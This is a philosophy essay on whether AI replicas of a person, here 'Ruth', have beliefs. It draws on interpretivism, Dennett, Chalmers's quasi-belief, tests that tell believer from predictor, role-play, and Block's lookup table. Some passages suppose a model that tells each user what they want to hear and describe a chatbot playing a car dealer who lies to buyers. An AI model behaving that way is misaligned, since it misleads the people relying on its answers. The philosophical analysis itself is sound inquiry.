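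One reason Goldstein and Levinstein consider for doubting that language models act on beliefs and desires is that a model can only produce text. They reply that a model still has plenty of different things it could write, and that they see no barrier to beliefs and desires in a human being who only ever acted through text. A dispositionalist might ask what else such a person was disposed to do or feel, as with Ruth after her stroke, but a pure interpretivist needs only text varied enough to interpret.

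They also cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues in which models played games that economists use to study cooperation. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had already played the responder, but ChatGPT-4's offers did not change. When ChatGPT-4 had already been the proposer, it tended to ask for less as the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests planning. They find stronger evidence in coding agents, which break a task into steps, run tests and try something else when a plan fails.

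Their second reason for doubt, which they regard as potentially the most serious, is instability. If a small change in the wording of a question makes a model behave very differently, its behaviour is hard to see as a means to any one goal. They suggest two replies, both with consequences for replicas.

The first reply is that every conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent that plays chess with you on Tuesday has no interest in the poetry that another agent wrote for you on Monday. If so, Ruth's replica is many believers. One student may talk an agent out of its view of free will while another student finds a different agent still convinced, and neither conversation counts against the other. There would then be no single answer to whether "the replica" shares Ruth's belief, because some of the agents would share it and others wouldn't.

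The second reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and looks unstable because it pleases different users in different ways. In that case the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This reply preserves the claim that models have beliefs, but it makes asking a replica a less reliable way to learn what it believes. A replica whose main goal is to please may tell an admirer of Ruth's that free will is compatible with determinism and tell a sceptic that the question is wide open. The best interpretation would then attribute to it beliefs about what each user wants to hear, and perhaps no belief about free will.

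In Smolin and Wilder's tests, strong models answered reworded questions more consistently than weaker ones, so the instability objection probably has less force now than when critics first raised it. These results don't settle whether replicas are as stable. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have robust enough dispositions to act.

Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a language model might be like a library, which passes on what people have written without believing any of it. A model could be like this and still produce novel sentences, because their words can inherit their meanings from human authors. Novel names are harder to explain. Suppose Ruth's replica is discussing the man who keeps a promise only because a hypnotist told him to. It names him "the Puppet of Padua" and uses the name correctly for the rest of the conversation. No human author used that name for this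 character, so its reference can't be inherited. The reference is easy to explain if the replica intended to refer to him, and an interpretationist may well hold that it did. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim to have shown that interpretationism is true, and they add that on this theory very simple creatures can have beliefs too.

### Conditions beyond interpretability

Some philosophers think a believer must be interpretable and meet a further condition. Grace Helton argues that you believe something only if you are obliged to change your mind in response to strong evidence against it. Since nobody is obliged to do what they can't do, a believer must be able to change its mind. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so a model may seem unable to believe anything.

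Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can learn within a conversation. If the prompt gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi, for example, the model often does better when it is asked for Marie Curie's. It forgets what it has learned when the conversation ends, but people forget too. As a compromise, they suggest that the states stored in the parameters may not be beliefs, because no evidence presented to the model can change them. The temporary states that arise as it processes a conversation can still be beliefs. On this view a replica would have occurrent beliefs but no standing ones, so it would share Ruth's belief about free will only while it was working on a question.

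Belief may also require a certain kind of past. Davidson himself denied in 1987 that Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of him created by chance when lightning strikes, would have any thoughts, because it had never learned its words in contact with the things they refer to. Anyone who accepts this has to ask whether training on Ruth's letters gives the replica the right kind of history, since Ruth had such contact but the replica did not.

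A third condition is autonomy. Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the goals of today's agents, so any desires we attribute to them are "parasitic on explicit instructions". Ruth's replica answers questions about free will because a company built it to. But the source of a goal can't alone settle whether an agent has beliefs, since a new lecturer may teach a subject only because the head of department told her to, and she still has beliefs about it.

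Dennett had a more radical reply to this kind of objection. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he imagined that you build a robot to carry your frozen body to the twenty-fifth century. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots seeking the same resources. It has all its goals because you wanted to survive. Dennett argued that natural selection likewise built human bodies to carry genes, so if the robot's goals are only borrowed, ours are too. On this argument, the fact that a company gave a replica its goals doesn't make them any less real.

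The robot is autonomous in another sense, however, because it has to look after itself for centuries and can fail. Ruth's replica does nothing until somebody types a question, and it has no projects of its own that could go well or badly. Someone who thinks belief requires this kind of autonomy can accept Dennett's argument about borrowed purposes and still deny that the replica has beliefs. That denial would be harder to defend if the replica had a memory, a budget and a long-running task.

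### Dennett on chess machines and counterfeit people

Dennett's early examples of systems that we understand by attributing beliefs included chess computers. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), he observed that the best way to beat one is usually to ignore its circuits and program and ask what move a rational player would make. He called lingering doubts about whether the machine really has beliefs misplaced, because he was claiming only that we can explain and predict its behaviour by attributing them. By 1981 he was making the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

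In his last decade Dennett was much less generous to machines. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he described the learning programs of the day as tools rather than colleagues, since they weren't agents with purposes of their own. He thought the main danger was that people would overestimate how much such programs understood and give them more authority than was warranted. These claims are about agency and understanding, but if a system can't have beliefs without desires, they also imply that the programs had no beliefs.

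In 2023 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about what he called "counterfeit people", artificial characters that can pass for human online. He considered them more dangerous than counterfeit money, because people who can't tell whom they are talking to lose the trust that a free society depends on. He wanted the law to hold their makers responsible and companies to mark the output of their systems, much as banknotes have patterns that copying machines can detect. He also explained that people would be fooled because we adopt the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, and even experts find this almost impossible to resist.

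Part of the early theory allows the later verdict. In "Conditions of Personhood" (1976), Dennett had already separated believers from persons. To be a person, a believer must also be able to take the intentional stance towards others in return, communicate in a demanding sense, and be conscious of itself in a special way. So a replica of Ruth can be a counterfeit person and still be a believer, just as a chess machine could be a believer without being a person.

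Denying that the replica has purposes is harder to reconcile with Dennett's early view. He attributed a desire to win to the chess machine, though it had no need to win and its programmers had chosen the goal. By the same standard, Ruth's replica, whose behavior is far more varied, should count as wanting to help students understand free will. An early Dennettian who wants to exclude the replica has to argue that the attribution predicts its behavior badly, perhaps because the replica gives way under pressure, or that some other explanation predicts better. Otherwise they must add autonomy as a condition, and then they should stop attributing beliefs to the chess machine too.

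The comparison with money suggests that having beliefs requires the right history, since even a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery if the wrong people printed it. But the theory in "True Believers" concerns how well we can predict a system, so a system's origin matters only if it affects what the system will do.

### Whether interpretivism attributes too much

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita (2026) objects that the intentional stance lets us attribute beliefs too freely. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner by supposing it wants to find dust, and the chess computer Deep Blue by supposing it ponders its moves, though it may only be crunching data about possible positions. Words such as "believe" and "want" come from the study of creatures with brains, and philosophers still dispute what they mean. He thinks applying them to language models brings in assumptions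 about psychology that may not hold for the models.

The part about brains will not persuade a convinced interpretivist. She agrees that "Ruth believes that it will rain" is true only if Ruth has the belief, but she thinks that having a belief consists in being interpretable in the right way. Anyone who says that a system could be perfectly interpretable and still lack beliefs is assuming that she is wrong. DeVita's warning about confusion is more persuasive. A grieving son who hears that his mother's replica "believes" he did his best may well conclude that the replica has feelings, which interpretivists do not claim.

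DeVita proposes a neutral term, "B-state", in place of belief. A B-state links a query to a store of information and then to an output with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. Ruth's replica might have a B-state that links the question about free will to "They are compatible" with a certainty of 0.95. This avoids talk of minds, but it describes only one query at a time. It leaves out how one belief, combined with others, accounts for the replica's answers to questions about judges, promises and brain scans, which is what the interpreter found useful.

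Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, on the opposite side, argue directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they answer questions and make suggestions. Goldstein and Levinstein contrast this with their own method, which starts from existing theories of belief and checks whether models satisfy them. The direct argument depends on whether the replica really answers the student's question about free will or only produces text that looks like an answer. If only a believer can answer questions, an opponent will deny that the replica does, and if a recorded telephone menu can answer them too, then answering doesn't show that the replica has beliefs.

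### Quasi-belief

David Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a way to use the interpretivist's method without first settling this dispute. A system quasi-believes that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes p. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term, because he thinks most philosophers deny that being interpretable in this way is sufficient for belief. Quasi-desire is defined the same way. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, then other things being equal it will give that solution.

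Ruth's replica plausibly quasi-believes that free will is compatible with determinism, and so does Ruth, since she can be interpreted as believing it. So the two plausibly share a quasi-belief, and we can argue for this from their matched dispositions without a controversial premise about what belief is. But sharing a quasi-belief doesn't amount to much, because quasi-beliefs are easy to have. Chalmers calls them "cheap" and gives the example of a Roomba vacuum with a map, which we can interpret as believing that a flat has a certain layout. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have quasi-desires, and that we still have to find out whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

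Congdon also objects that a single instruction, such as one to play a villain, can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and doubts that something so easily displaced is a psychological state. But playing a part doesn't always change which beliefs an interpreter should attribute. When Ruth argues for an hour against her own view to help a student rehearse, the best interpretation is that she believes free will is compatible with determinism and wants to help him. If the replica does the same and returns to her view when the student asks what it really thinks, the same interpretation fits. If it never returns, the interpreter should drop the quasi-belief for the rest of that conversation. Chalmers accepts that models lack quasi-beliefs where they are too inconsistent, but he thinks current models have a consistent core large enough to support many quasi-beliefs.

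He identifies the bearer of quasi-beliefs with a thread, which is a series of computations linked by the history of one conversation, even if different machines carry them out. This is close to Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion of one agent per conversation. A thread that begins with Ruth's records in the prompt can quasi-believe what she believes, but its quasi-beliefs can differ from hers by the fiftieth message. A company claiming that its replica shares certain quasi-beliefs with Ruth would therefore have to specify which conversations it means and at what point in them.

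Quasi-belief resembles Schwitzgebel's belief* in not requiring consciousness, but we test for them differently. His conditions for belief* concern what a model says about p and about what follows from p, so a user can test them one proposition at a time. Quasi-beliefs come from an interpretation of the whole system, including its quasi-desires. Suppose a company instructs a replica to defend Ruth's published views in all circumstances and never to admit doubt. The replica might pass all of Schwitzgebel's tests for the belief about free will. An interpreter who looked at its other behavior, and saw, for example, that it defended a misprint in one of her articles just as firmly, would say that it quasi-desires to defend whatever she published, and might not attribute the quasi-belief about free will at all.

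Whether a quasi-belief is also a belief depends on which theory of belief is true. If pure interpretivism is true, every quasi-belief is a belief. If belief also requires consciousness, an inner representation, or one of the conditions that Helton and Davidson proposed, then showing that the replica has the quasi-belief is only what *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls "a starting point, not a destination", because the replica may still lack the belief.

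## Holding a belief and predicting what a believer would say

Suppose Ruth's replica says exactly what Ruth would say about free will, the trains from her town and anything else a user asks. Someone could accept this and still deny that the replica believes what it says, because a person doing a good impression of Ruth would say the same things without necessarily believing them. Two hypotheses could explain why the replica says that the trains are unreliable. According to the believer hypothesis, it believes that they are. According to the predictor hypothesis, it believes that Ruth would say so, or merely encodes this somehow, and it says what Ruth would say.

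Both hypotheses could be true at once. Ruth's sister may think the trains are unreliable and also know that Ruth would say so. The question is which of these states the replica's answers depend on. Let b be the probability the replica gives to the trains being unreliable, and r the probability it gives to Ruth saying that they are. If the replica answers as a believer, its answers depend on b, and changing r alone does not affect them. If it answers as a predictor, they depend on r. When b and r are both high, it will call the trains unreliable either way. To tell the hypotheses apart, we need a situation that changes one probability but not the other, or that gives the replica a reason to use one instead of the other.

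### Four tests

| What happens | If the replica believes that the trains are unreliable | If it only predicts Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks it to stop answering as Ruth and say whether the trains are reliable | It still calls them unreliable | It says it doesn't know, or gives the general model's opinion |
| A user shows it records in which 97 per cent of last year's trains ran on time. Ruth would dismiss them, because she thinks the company invents its figures | It becomes less sure | It dismisses the records |
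| A user has a hospital appointment and asks it to book the best train, whatever Ruth would do | It books one an hour early | It books whichever train the general model thinks best |
| After one lucky week, Ruth writes to a friend that the trains are wonderful, and the company adds her letter to the replica's records | It keeps its opinion and disagrees with her | It starts to praise the trains |

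The hospital booking separates the hypotheses because the result depends on the trains, not on Ruth. Suppose that missing the appointment would be ten times as bad as waiting an hour. The general model, which was trained on a great deal of text about railways but nothing by Ruth about this line, puts the chance that the nine o'clock train will make the user miss it at 0.04. The expected loss is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 hours of waiting, which is less than the certain one-hour wait with the eight o'clock, so a predictor no longer playing Ruth should book the nine o'clock. A replica that shared Ruth's belief might put the chance at 0.3, which would raise the expected loss to three hours, so it should book the eight o'clock.

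The punctuality records give a clear result only if the replica gives up the opinion when Ruth would have kept it. In that case, the replica is not simply predicting her, unless it predicts her badly. If it keeps the opinion, it may be predicting her, or it may have acquired her distrust of the company along with her opinion of the trains. If Ruth were open-minded, the test would show nothing, since a good predictor would expect her to change her mind.

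If the replica refuses to leave the role when asked, or says that it has no opinions, that is also not strong evidence about whether it shares the person's beliefs. A developer may have told it never to leave the role, and developers often train models to say that they have no opinions.

Ruth's letter shows most clearly how the hypotheses differ, because what counts as a mistake is different under each. If the replica only predicts what she would say, it was wrong to keep calling the trains unreliable after she changed her mind, even if every train that week was late. If it believes that the trains are unreliable, it is wrong only if the trains are punctual.

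A replica that matched Ruth perfectly would respond as she does in all four situations, whichever hypothesis was true. If somebody asked it to stop answering as Ruth, it would be puzzled, as she would be. Like her, it would dismiss the records, book the early train, and praise the trains after her lucky week. The tests can expose a predictor only if it differs from Ruth somewhere. A replica that says, "Speaking as a program, I think those trains look punctual," shows a disposition that Ruth lacks. So anyone who expects the tests to expose the replica is assuming that it matches her verbal dispositions only while it stays in the role. Anyone who thinks that even a perfect replica differs from Ruth has to look for the difference in its inner states or in how it produces its words.

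Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, doubts that a distinction of this sort always marks a real difference. He describes chatbots as players of a "chat game" whose aim is to give replies that are cooperative by human standards. On his view they have many beliefs but only one basic desire, to play this game. When he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married, it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. It then worked out where the bride was on the wedding day and where an admirer called Sally should go to see the town where he married. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these replies only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. He considers the objection that it might instead have beliefs about sentences, such as that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" makes a good reply. He suspects that both interpretations would predict the same replies,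 and that for someone like Dennett they are merely two notations for the same facts.

This is plausible for the chat game, because one of its rules is that replies should be true, so a belief about Balzac will match a belief about which reply is good. But a replica follows a different rule, on which a reply is good if Ruth would give it. Wherever Ruth is wrong, the good reply is false, and the replica can believe that the reply is good without believing what it says.

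### The actor, the biographer and the method actor

An actor playing Ruth can say every night that the trains are a disgrace and still rely on the last train that could get the actor home before midnight. Ruth's biographer can report her opinions as accurately as the replica can, but writes "Ruth thought" before them. If the biographer sees a letter in which Ruth praises the trains, she corrects the book without checking how the trains run, because the book describes Ruth's opinions. According to the predictor hypothesis, the replica is like this biographer but leaves out "Ruth thought".

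A method actor prepares to play Ruth by living as her for months, catching early trains and grumbling on the platform. Unlike the replica, the actor shares many of Ruth's nonverbal dispositions. But we would still expect the actor to take the nine o'clock train in an emergency if it was the sensible one. If the actor kept leaving an hour early long after the film came out, and explained that the trains were unreliable, we would say playing Ruth had changed the actor's mind.

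A dispositionalist can explain these judgements without supposing that a believer performs some inner act that the actor does not. The actor's complaints are part of a pattern of behaviour that includes learning lines, collecting wages and stopping when the curtain falls, whereas Ruth's go with taking early trains and waiting on cold platforms.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an improviser more than to an actor who has studied a part in advance. They imagine a game of twenty questions in which we tell the chatbot to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it. The chatbot makes up answers that fit its earlier ones, so if we ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate that reply, it may name something else. They suggest that it treats its own character in the same way, keeping open a range of characters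 that fit the conversation so far. A large collection of Ruth's letters would narrow that range a great deal, but the replica may still play a slightly different Ruth each time on subjects the letters don't cover.

### Sincerity and normal conditions

Ruth is disposed to say that the trains are unreliable when somebody asks her, but only if she answers sincerely. Answering sincerely means, roughly, saying what one believes, so a dispositionalist who relied on sincerity would be using belief to define belief. The dispositionalist has to describe the right conditions in other terms, for example that nobody has bribed Ruth, that she isn't on stage, and that she isn't helping a student rehearse for a debate. Schwitzgebel's phrase "all else being equal" stands in for a list of such conditions. For a replica, the dispositionalist also has to decide how to treat the instruction to answer as Ruth.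 The replica's answers count as its own if the instruction is part of normal conditions, but not if it is like being on stage.

Knowing which conditions are most common doesn't settle this. An actor in a long run may spend more of her waking hours as Ruth than as herself, and we still wouldn't judge what she thinks of the trains by her performance. The developer's intention doesn't settle it either, since a playwright also intends the actor to speak as the character.

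Keeling and Street (2026) offer a better criterion in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. In their example, two friends play Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta as the Ruthless Queen and Callum as Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict what Roberta will say next by supposing that the Queen wants order at court. But he can predict it equally well by supposing that Roberta wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about what the Queen is like. This second explanation also works when the game stops, or when one of them breaks a rule and they step out of character to discuss it. It requires only Roberta's and Callum's minds, while the first adds minds for the Queen and Cadenza. Keeling and Street conclude that, even on an interpretivist theory, the Queen has no mind of her own.

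By this criterion, the conditions outside the game are the ones that reveal Roberta's beliefs, because what she believes and wants there explains what she does inside it, and not the other way round. If a general chatbot agrees to impersonate Ruth for ten minutes and then goes back to helping with a tax form, what it was doing before and after explains the impersonation, so its complaints about the trains aren't evidence of what it believes about them. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a replica that only ever impersonates Ruth.

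Some philosophers would deny that a replica can be sincere. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reports Bernard Williams's argument that only someone who could choose to assert a thing insincerely can assert it sincerely, which requires a will that machines lack. If Williams is right, the replica makes no assertions. It could still have beliefs, since a dog can't choose to lie but may believe that the cat is up the tree.

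Shanahan and his co-authors suggest some signs that don't depend on the notion of sincerity. If a chatbot is making something up, its answers will vary widely when the program generates them again. If it is playing someone who makes an honest mistake, they will vary little. A chatbot playing a deceptive character may also give steady answers in one conversation but will tell different people different things. In their example, a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can detect the lies. A user could likewise ask Ruth's replica about the trains while posing as an old friend, and again while posing as the railway's press officer. If its answers differ, it may be telling people what they want to hear, though it may also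 be reproducing Ruth's politeness to press officers. If they agree, we have ruled out some kinds of pretence, but a replica that only predicted Ruth's answers accurately would be just as consistent as one that shared her beliefs.

### Dispositions that an instruction hides or creates

Philosophers say that the foam around a packed wine glass *masks* its fragility. A rubber ball chilled in liquid nitrogen, by contrast, shatters if we drop it and bounces again once it has warmed up. The cold makes the ball brittle for a while, rather than bringing out a brittleness it had all along.

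When a model is instructed to answer as Ruth, the instruction might work in either way. Suppose a general model tends to say that the trains in Ruth's region are fairly punctual. If the instruction works like the foam, the model still has this tendency, and the instruction only stops it from showing. If it works like the cold, it temporarily replaces the model's usual dispositions with Ruth's.

It helps to separate the model from the model together with its prompt. Let s be the prompt that contains the instruction and Ruth's records, and q the question whether the trains are reliable. We might find that

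P("unreliable" | s, q) = 0.95 and P("unreliable" | q) = 0.2.

If we treat s as one of the triggering conditions, the model is always disposed to call the trains unreliable when given s and asked q. But this disposition is not part of the profile for believing that the trains are unreliable, any more than a mimic's ability to imitate Ruth's voice is. The same model is also disposed to praise the trains when told to answer as the railway's chairman. If we instead treat s as part of the object that has the disposition, the prompted model is disposed to call the trains unreliable whenever it is asked q, and this disposition does belong in the profile.

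A profile may be real even if a change of prompt removes it, because a disposition doesn't have to last long to be real, as the chilled ball suggests. But Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* add a requirement that brittleness lacks, which is that the pattern should be fairly stable unless somebody presents new evidence. Deleting the line "You are Ruth" from the prompt presents no evidence about trains. If the deletion reverses the answer, the answer depended on something irrelevant to trains.

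People also lose beliefs without evidence, for example after a blow to the head, and we don't conclude that they never had them. Whether someone has a belief seems to depend on how easily they would lose it in this way in the circumstances they actually meet. If a company prevents users from altering the prompt, the replica's opinion of the trains may be more stable than Ruth's. But the opinion is very unstable if any user can type "Now be the chairman" and get a defence of the railway.

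A model that a developer has fine-tuned on Ruth's letters tends to call the trains unreliable without any prompt. If a user then tells it to be the chairman, it is more natural to treat the chairman, rather than Ruth, as the role the model is playing, provided it returns to Ruth's opinion afterwards.

### A part with nobody behind it

A developer might train a replica of Ruth so thoroughly that it has no other role to return to. If asked to stop being Ruth, it would respond with the same puzzlement she would. We could then no longer say that it only plays Ruth the way an actor does, because an actor has another life with separate beliefs.

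Shanahan and his co-authors accept that there is nothing behind the role, but they draw the opposite conclusion about belief, that the program has none even though the character it plays can appear to. They write that with chatbots built on raw language models, "it is role-play all the way down". In their example, a helpful assistant whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. A person who said this would be making an honest mistake. On their account, the chatbot doesn't literally believe it, but is playing a truthful character with the beliefs of a knowledgeable person from before that tournament.

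This account is hard to combine with dispositionalism when the role is permanent. If there is nothing to the system beyond the part it plays, all its dispositions are those of the part, and a dispositionalist has no other basis for attributing beliefs to it. A predictor should at least be able to treat Ruth's opinion as Ruth's, if only by planning around her mistakes. Shanahan and his co-authors similarly concede that once a chatbot can send email or spend money, the difference between playing someone who acts for herself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot". They also limit their account to models without further training from human feedback, and think the distinction between the program and its characters may begin to break down in models that have had it. So the account applies only partly to commercial chatbots.

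We can test how deeply training instils a character's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play ten historical figures and five typical people of some period. After ordinary fine-tuning on 300 questions with in-character answers, the largest model stayed in character 98 per cent of the time when asked about its name, birthplace and so on.

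The researchers next wrote a claim into the model's side of the conversation that the character would have accepted but that we now know to be false. For Darwin, the claims included that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. They then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned model stood by the claim only 14 per cent of the time, although its prompt still described the character. When they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, it reasoned from the claim 35 per cent of the time. Neither hypothesis fits these results well, because a model with Darwin's belief would usually have defended it, and so would a model that was good at predicting Darwin.

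Sturgeon and his co-authors produced much greater commitment with a longer procedure. They wrote a short description of each character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the description over its usual answers, and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. After this training, the model defended the claims 62 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 70 per cent of the time. For a smaller model, the figures were 42 and 54 per cent.

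These figures support the idea that training can deepen a part, and that a replica can sound right long before it has much of the profile. They come from one fixed challenge that offered no evidence, and another model judged the replies. The claims also contradicted what the models had learned from the rest of their training. Ruth's opinion about her local trains contradicts very little of that, so it might be easier to instil. Sturgeon and colleagues also examined the models' internal states for signs of a change in what they treated as true, which matters most to a representationalist.

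### Beliefs that vary with context

A defender of the replica can point out that the beliefs people profess also depend on the situation. Geraldine denies over lunch that her son smokes but suspects at two in the morning that he does. A man might speak as a convinced socialist among his friends and as a cautious investor at the bank. If we still credit such people with beliefs, it seems harsh to deny that a replica has them just because its answers vary with its prompt.

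But a person carries memories from one setting to the other. If the socialist's friends hear about his investments and tease him, he will be embarrassed, or explain himself, or sell some shares. A replica usually carries no memory between conversations, so what it says to the user who hears Ruth's complaints doesn't affect what it says to the user who hears the chairman's praise. A replica with a shared memory across conversations would be more like the socialist.

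For an interpretivist, the lack of connection between sessions may be a reason to count each one as a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest. If so, changing the prompt starts a conversation with a different believer, one who likes trains, rather than removing the first believer's profile. Similarly, Keeling and Street say that when a prompt abruptly transforms a character in the middle of a conversation, a new character may have replaced the old one.

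This answers the complaint about instability, but it doesn't rule out the predictor hypothesis, because a user can still ask the model to drop its role within a single conversation. If a user spends an hour with Ruth's replica, asks what it really thinks of the trains, and gets a different answer from the one Ruth would give, the best interpretation of that conversation is that a predictor was playing Ruth. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention an argument by Raphaël Millière that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that are sensitive to the prompt. If training, the developer's prompt and the user's instructions each push an agent toward different goals, there may be no single set of goals for an interpreter to find, even within one conversation.

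### Do simulated characters have beliefs?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any lasting character with mental states exists in a conversation with a chatbot. He points out that each step is a separate processing event, and that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may handle successive replies. He concludes that the companion who seems to be there throughout is an illusion.

Keeling and Street disagree with Birch about where the character is found. They think it arises in the conversation between the user and the model, and that its beliefs and desires are real if we need them to predict the conversation efficiently. They reject two rival explanations. The first is that the model has a mind and plays the character, as Roberta plays the Queen. They object that several copies or versions of a model may contribute to one character, and that models produce text outside conversations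 that makes no sense as the behaviour of a person. The second is that the user imagines the character, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* does with Wilson, a volleyball with a painted face. They object that two people who separately tried to predict what Wilson would "do" next would have no reason to agree, whereas two people predicting a chatbot could test their guesses against its answers and correct them in the same way.

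They claim only that the view is plausible if interpretivism is true, and they leave open whether characters are conscious. They also exclude thin characters. If a user types only "You are a pirate", the instruction is enough to explain the pirate talk, and attributing beliefs to the pirate adds nothing. A replica with twenty years of Ruth's letters is a much better candidate for having beliefs.

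However, their argument from Dungeons and Dragons raises a difficulty for replicas that it doesn't raise for ordinary chatbots. We can predict what Ruth's replica will say about the trains by asking what Ruth herself believes and supposing that the program copies her. This explanation needs only one believer, Ruth, who exists anyway. If we should prefer the explanation with fewer minds, then the more accurate the replica is, the weaker the case that it has beliefs of its own. The case is strongest where Ruth's beliefs can't predict the replies, for example when the replica learns that the student it is talking to has an exam tomorrow and adjusts its explanations. Ruth has no beliefs about that student. But once we need a believer to explain these replies, attributing the belief about the trains to it as well is only a small further assumption. This leaves open whether that believer is the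 model, the character or what Chalmers calls a thread.

Mallory is more sceptical about what chatbots say. Many theories of meaning require a speaker to have intentions, follow conventions or stand in the right causal relations to things, and Mallory thinks that on nearly all of them a chatbot's words are literally meaningless. People who talk to chatbots need not be deluded, because they may be playing a game of make-believe in which the words are a prop, like a doll that children treat as a baby. Such games can teach us facts about the world. For example, if someone says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is.

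On this account, when a son talks to a replica of his dead mother, it is true only within the game that she is speaking and that she believes he did his best. He may still learn what she thought if her letters support what the replica says. The account describes him well if he knows he is talking to a replica and treats the conversation as a kind of play. It doesn't describe someone who mistakes the replica for a living person online, since that person isn't playing. It is also less helpful when the replica books trains, because the traveller really does arrive early or late. Mallory offers the theory only for the chatbots of 2023 and earlier, and allows that it may not apply to later systems.

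## Whether the process behind the words matters

If a replica matched Ruth in everything she would say, no conversation could show whether it believed its words or only predicted hers. We could still look at how it produces its words. Dispositionalists generally hold that the process doesn't matter as long as the dispositions are right. The best-known objection uses the example of a machine that gives all the right replies by looking them up.

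### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible verbal replies to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he means thought or reason, which even a dull person has.

People can type only so many words in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every one in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers write them as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. A machine stores the list. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the user answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the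 fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

Block's machine can respond sensibly to anything a user might type, though it only matches strings of letters. Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that whatever intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He doesn't require that process to resemble ours. If Martians wrote for our journals and we enjoyed their films, he argues, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked differently.

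Suppose a company builds such a table for Ruth. For everything a user could type at every point in an hour's conversation, it stores the reply she would give. Its replies defend her view of free will however the user words the question, and they argue the other side when a student wants to rehearse. For at least an hour, the table satisfies Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*. So if premise 3b is true, and verbal dispositions are enough for belief, the table believes that free will is compatible with determinism. If the table believes nothing, the premise is false.

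Block's conclusion is about intelligence, because he thought older objections had already refuted behaviourist accounts of belief. But something that cannot think presumably has no beliefs either.

### The size of the table

Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He assumes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, the number of possible conversations is

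(10^15)^100 = 10^1500.

Ruth's table can be smaller if it stores only one reply at each point. Then only the user's fifty sentences multiply the possibilities, which gives (10^15)^50 = 10^750. For comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

Real users can type more than sensible sentences of twenty words. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows them up to 500 characters a turn, mostly in common words, and counts roughly 10^367 possible messages. Over fifty exchanges, that makes 10^(367 × 50) = 10^18,350 conversations. McDermott gives 10^17,500, but the table would be too large to build either way, since even the replies to the user's first message would not fit in the universe.

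Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation a given store could cover. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which comes to 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If we generously allow one bit of storage per conversation, a store of N bits can cover

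T = log₂ N / 16.7 seconds.

| Store | Longest conversation it could cover |
|---|---|
| A sphere one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth, holding one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the universe, holding one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |

A universe ten times as wide would raise the limit by only 0.6 seconds. Shieber lowers it to about 27 seconds when he allows for the time signals take to cross the store.

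### Whether an impossible machine can refute a theory

Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, so it doesn't matter if nobody could build it. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Premise 3b is open to the same kind of counterexample because it is a claim about what is enough for belief. Dispositionalists who support their theory with imaginary aliens also can't easily object that Block's lookup table is imaginary.

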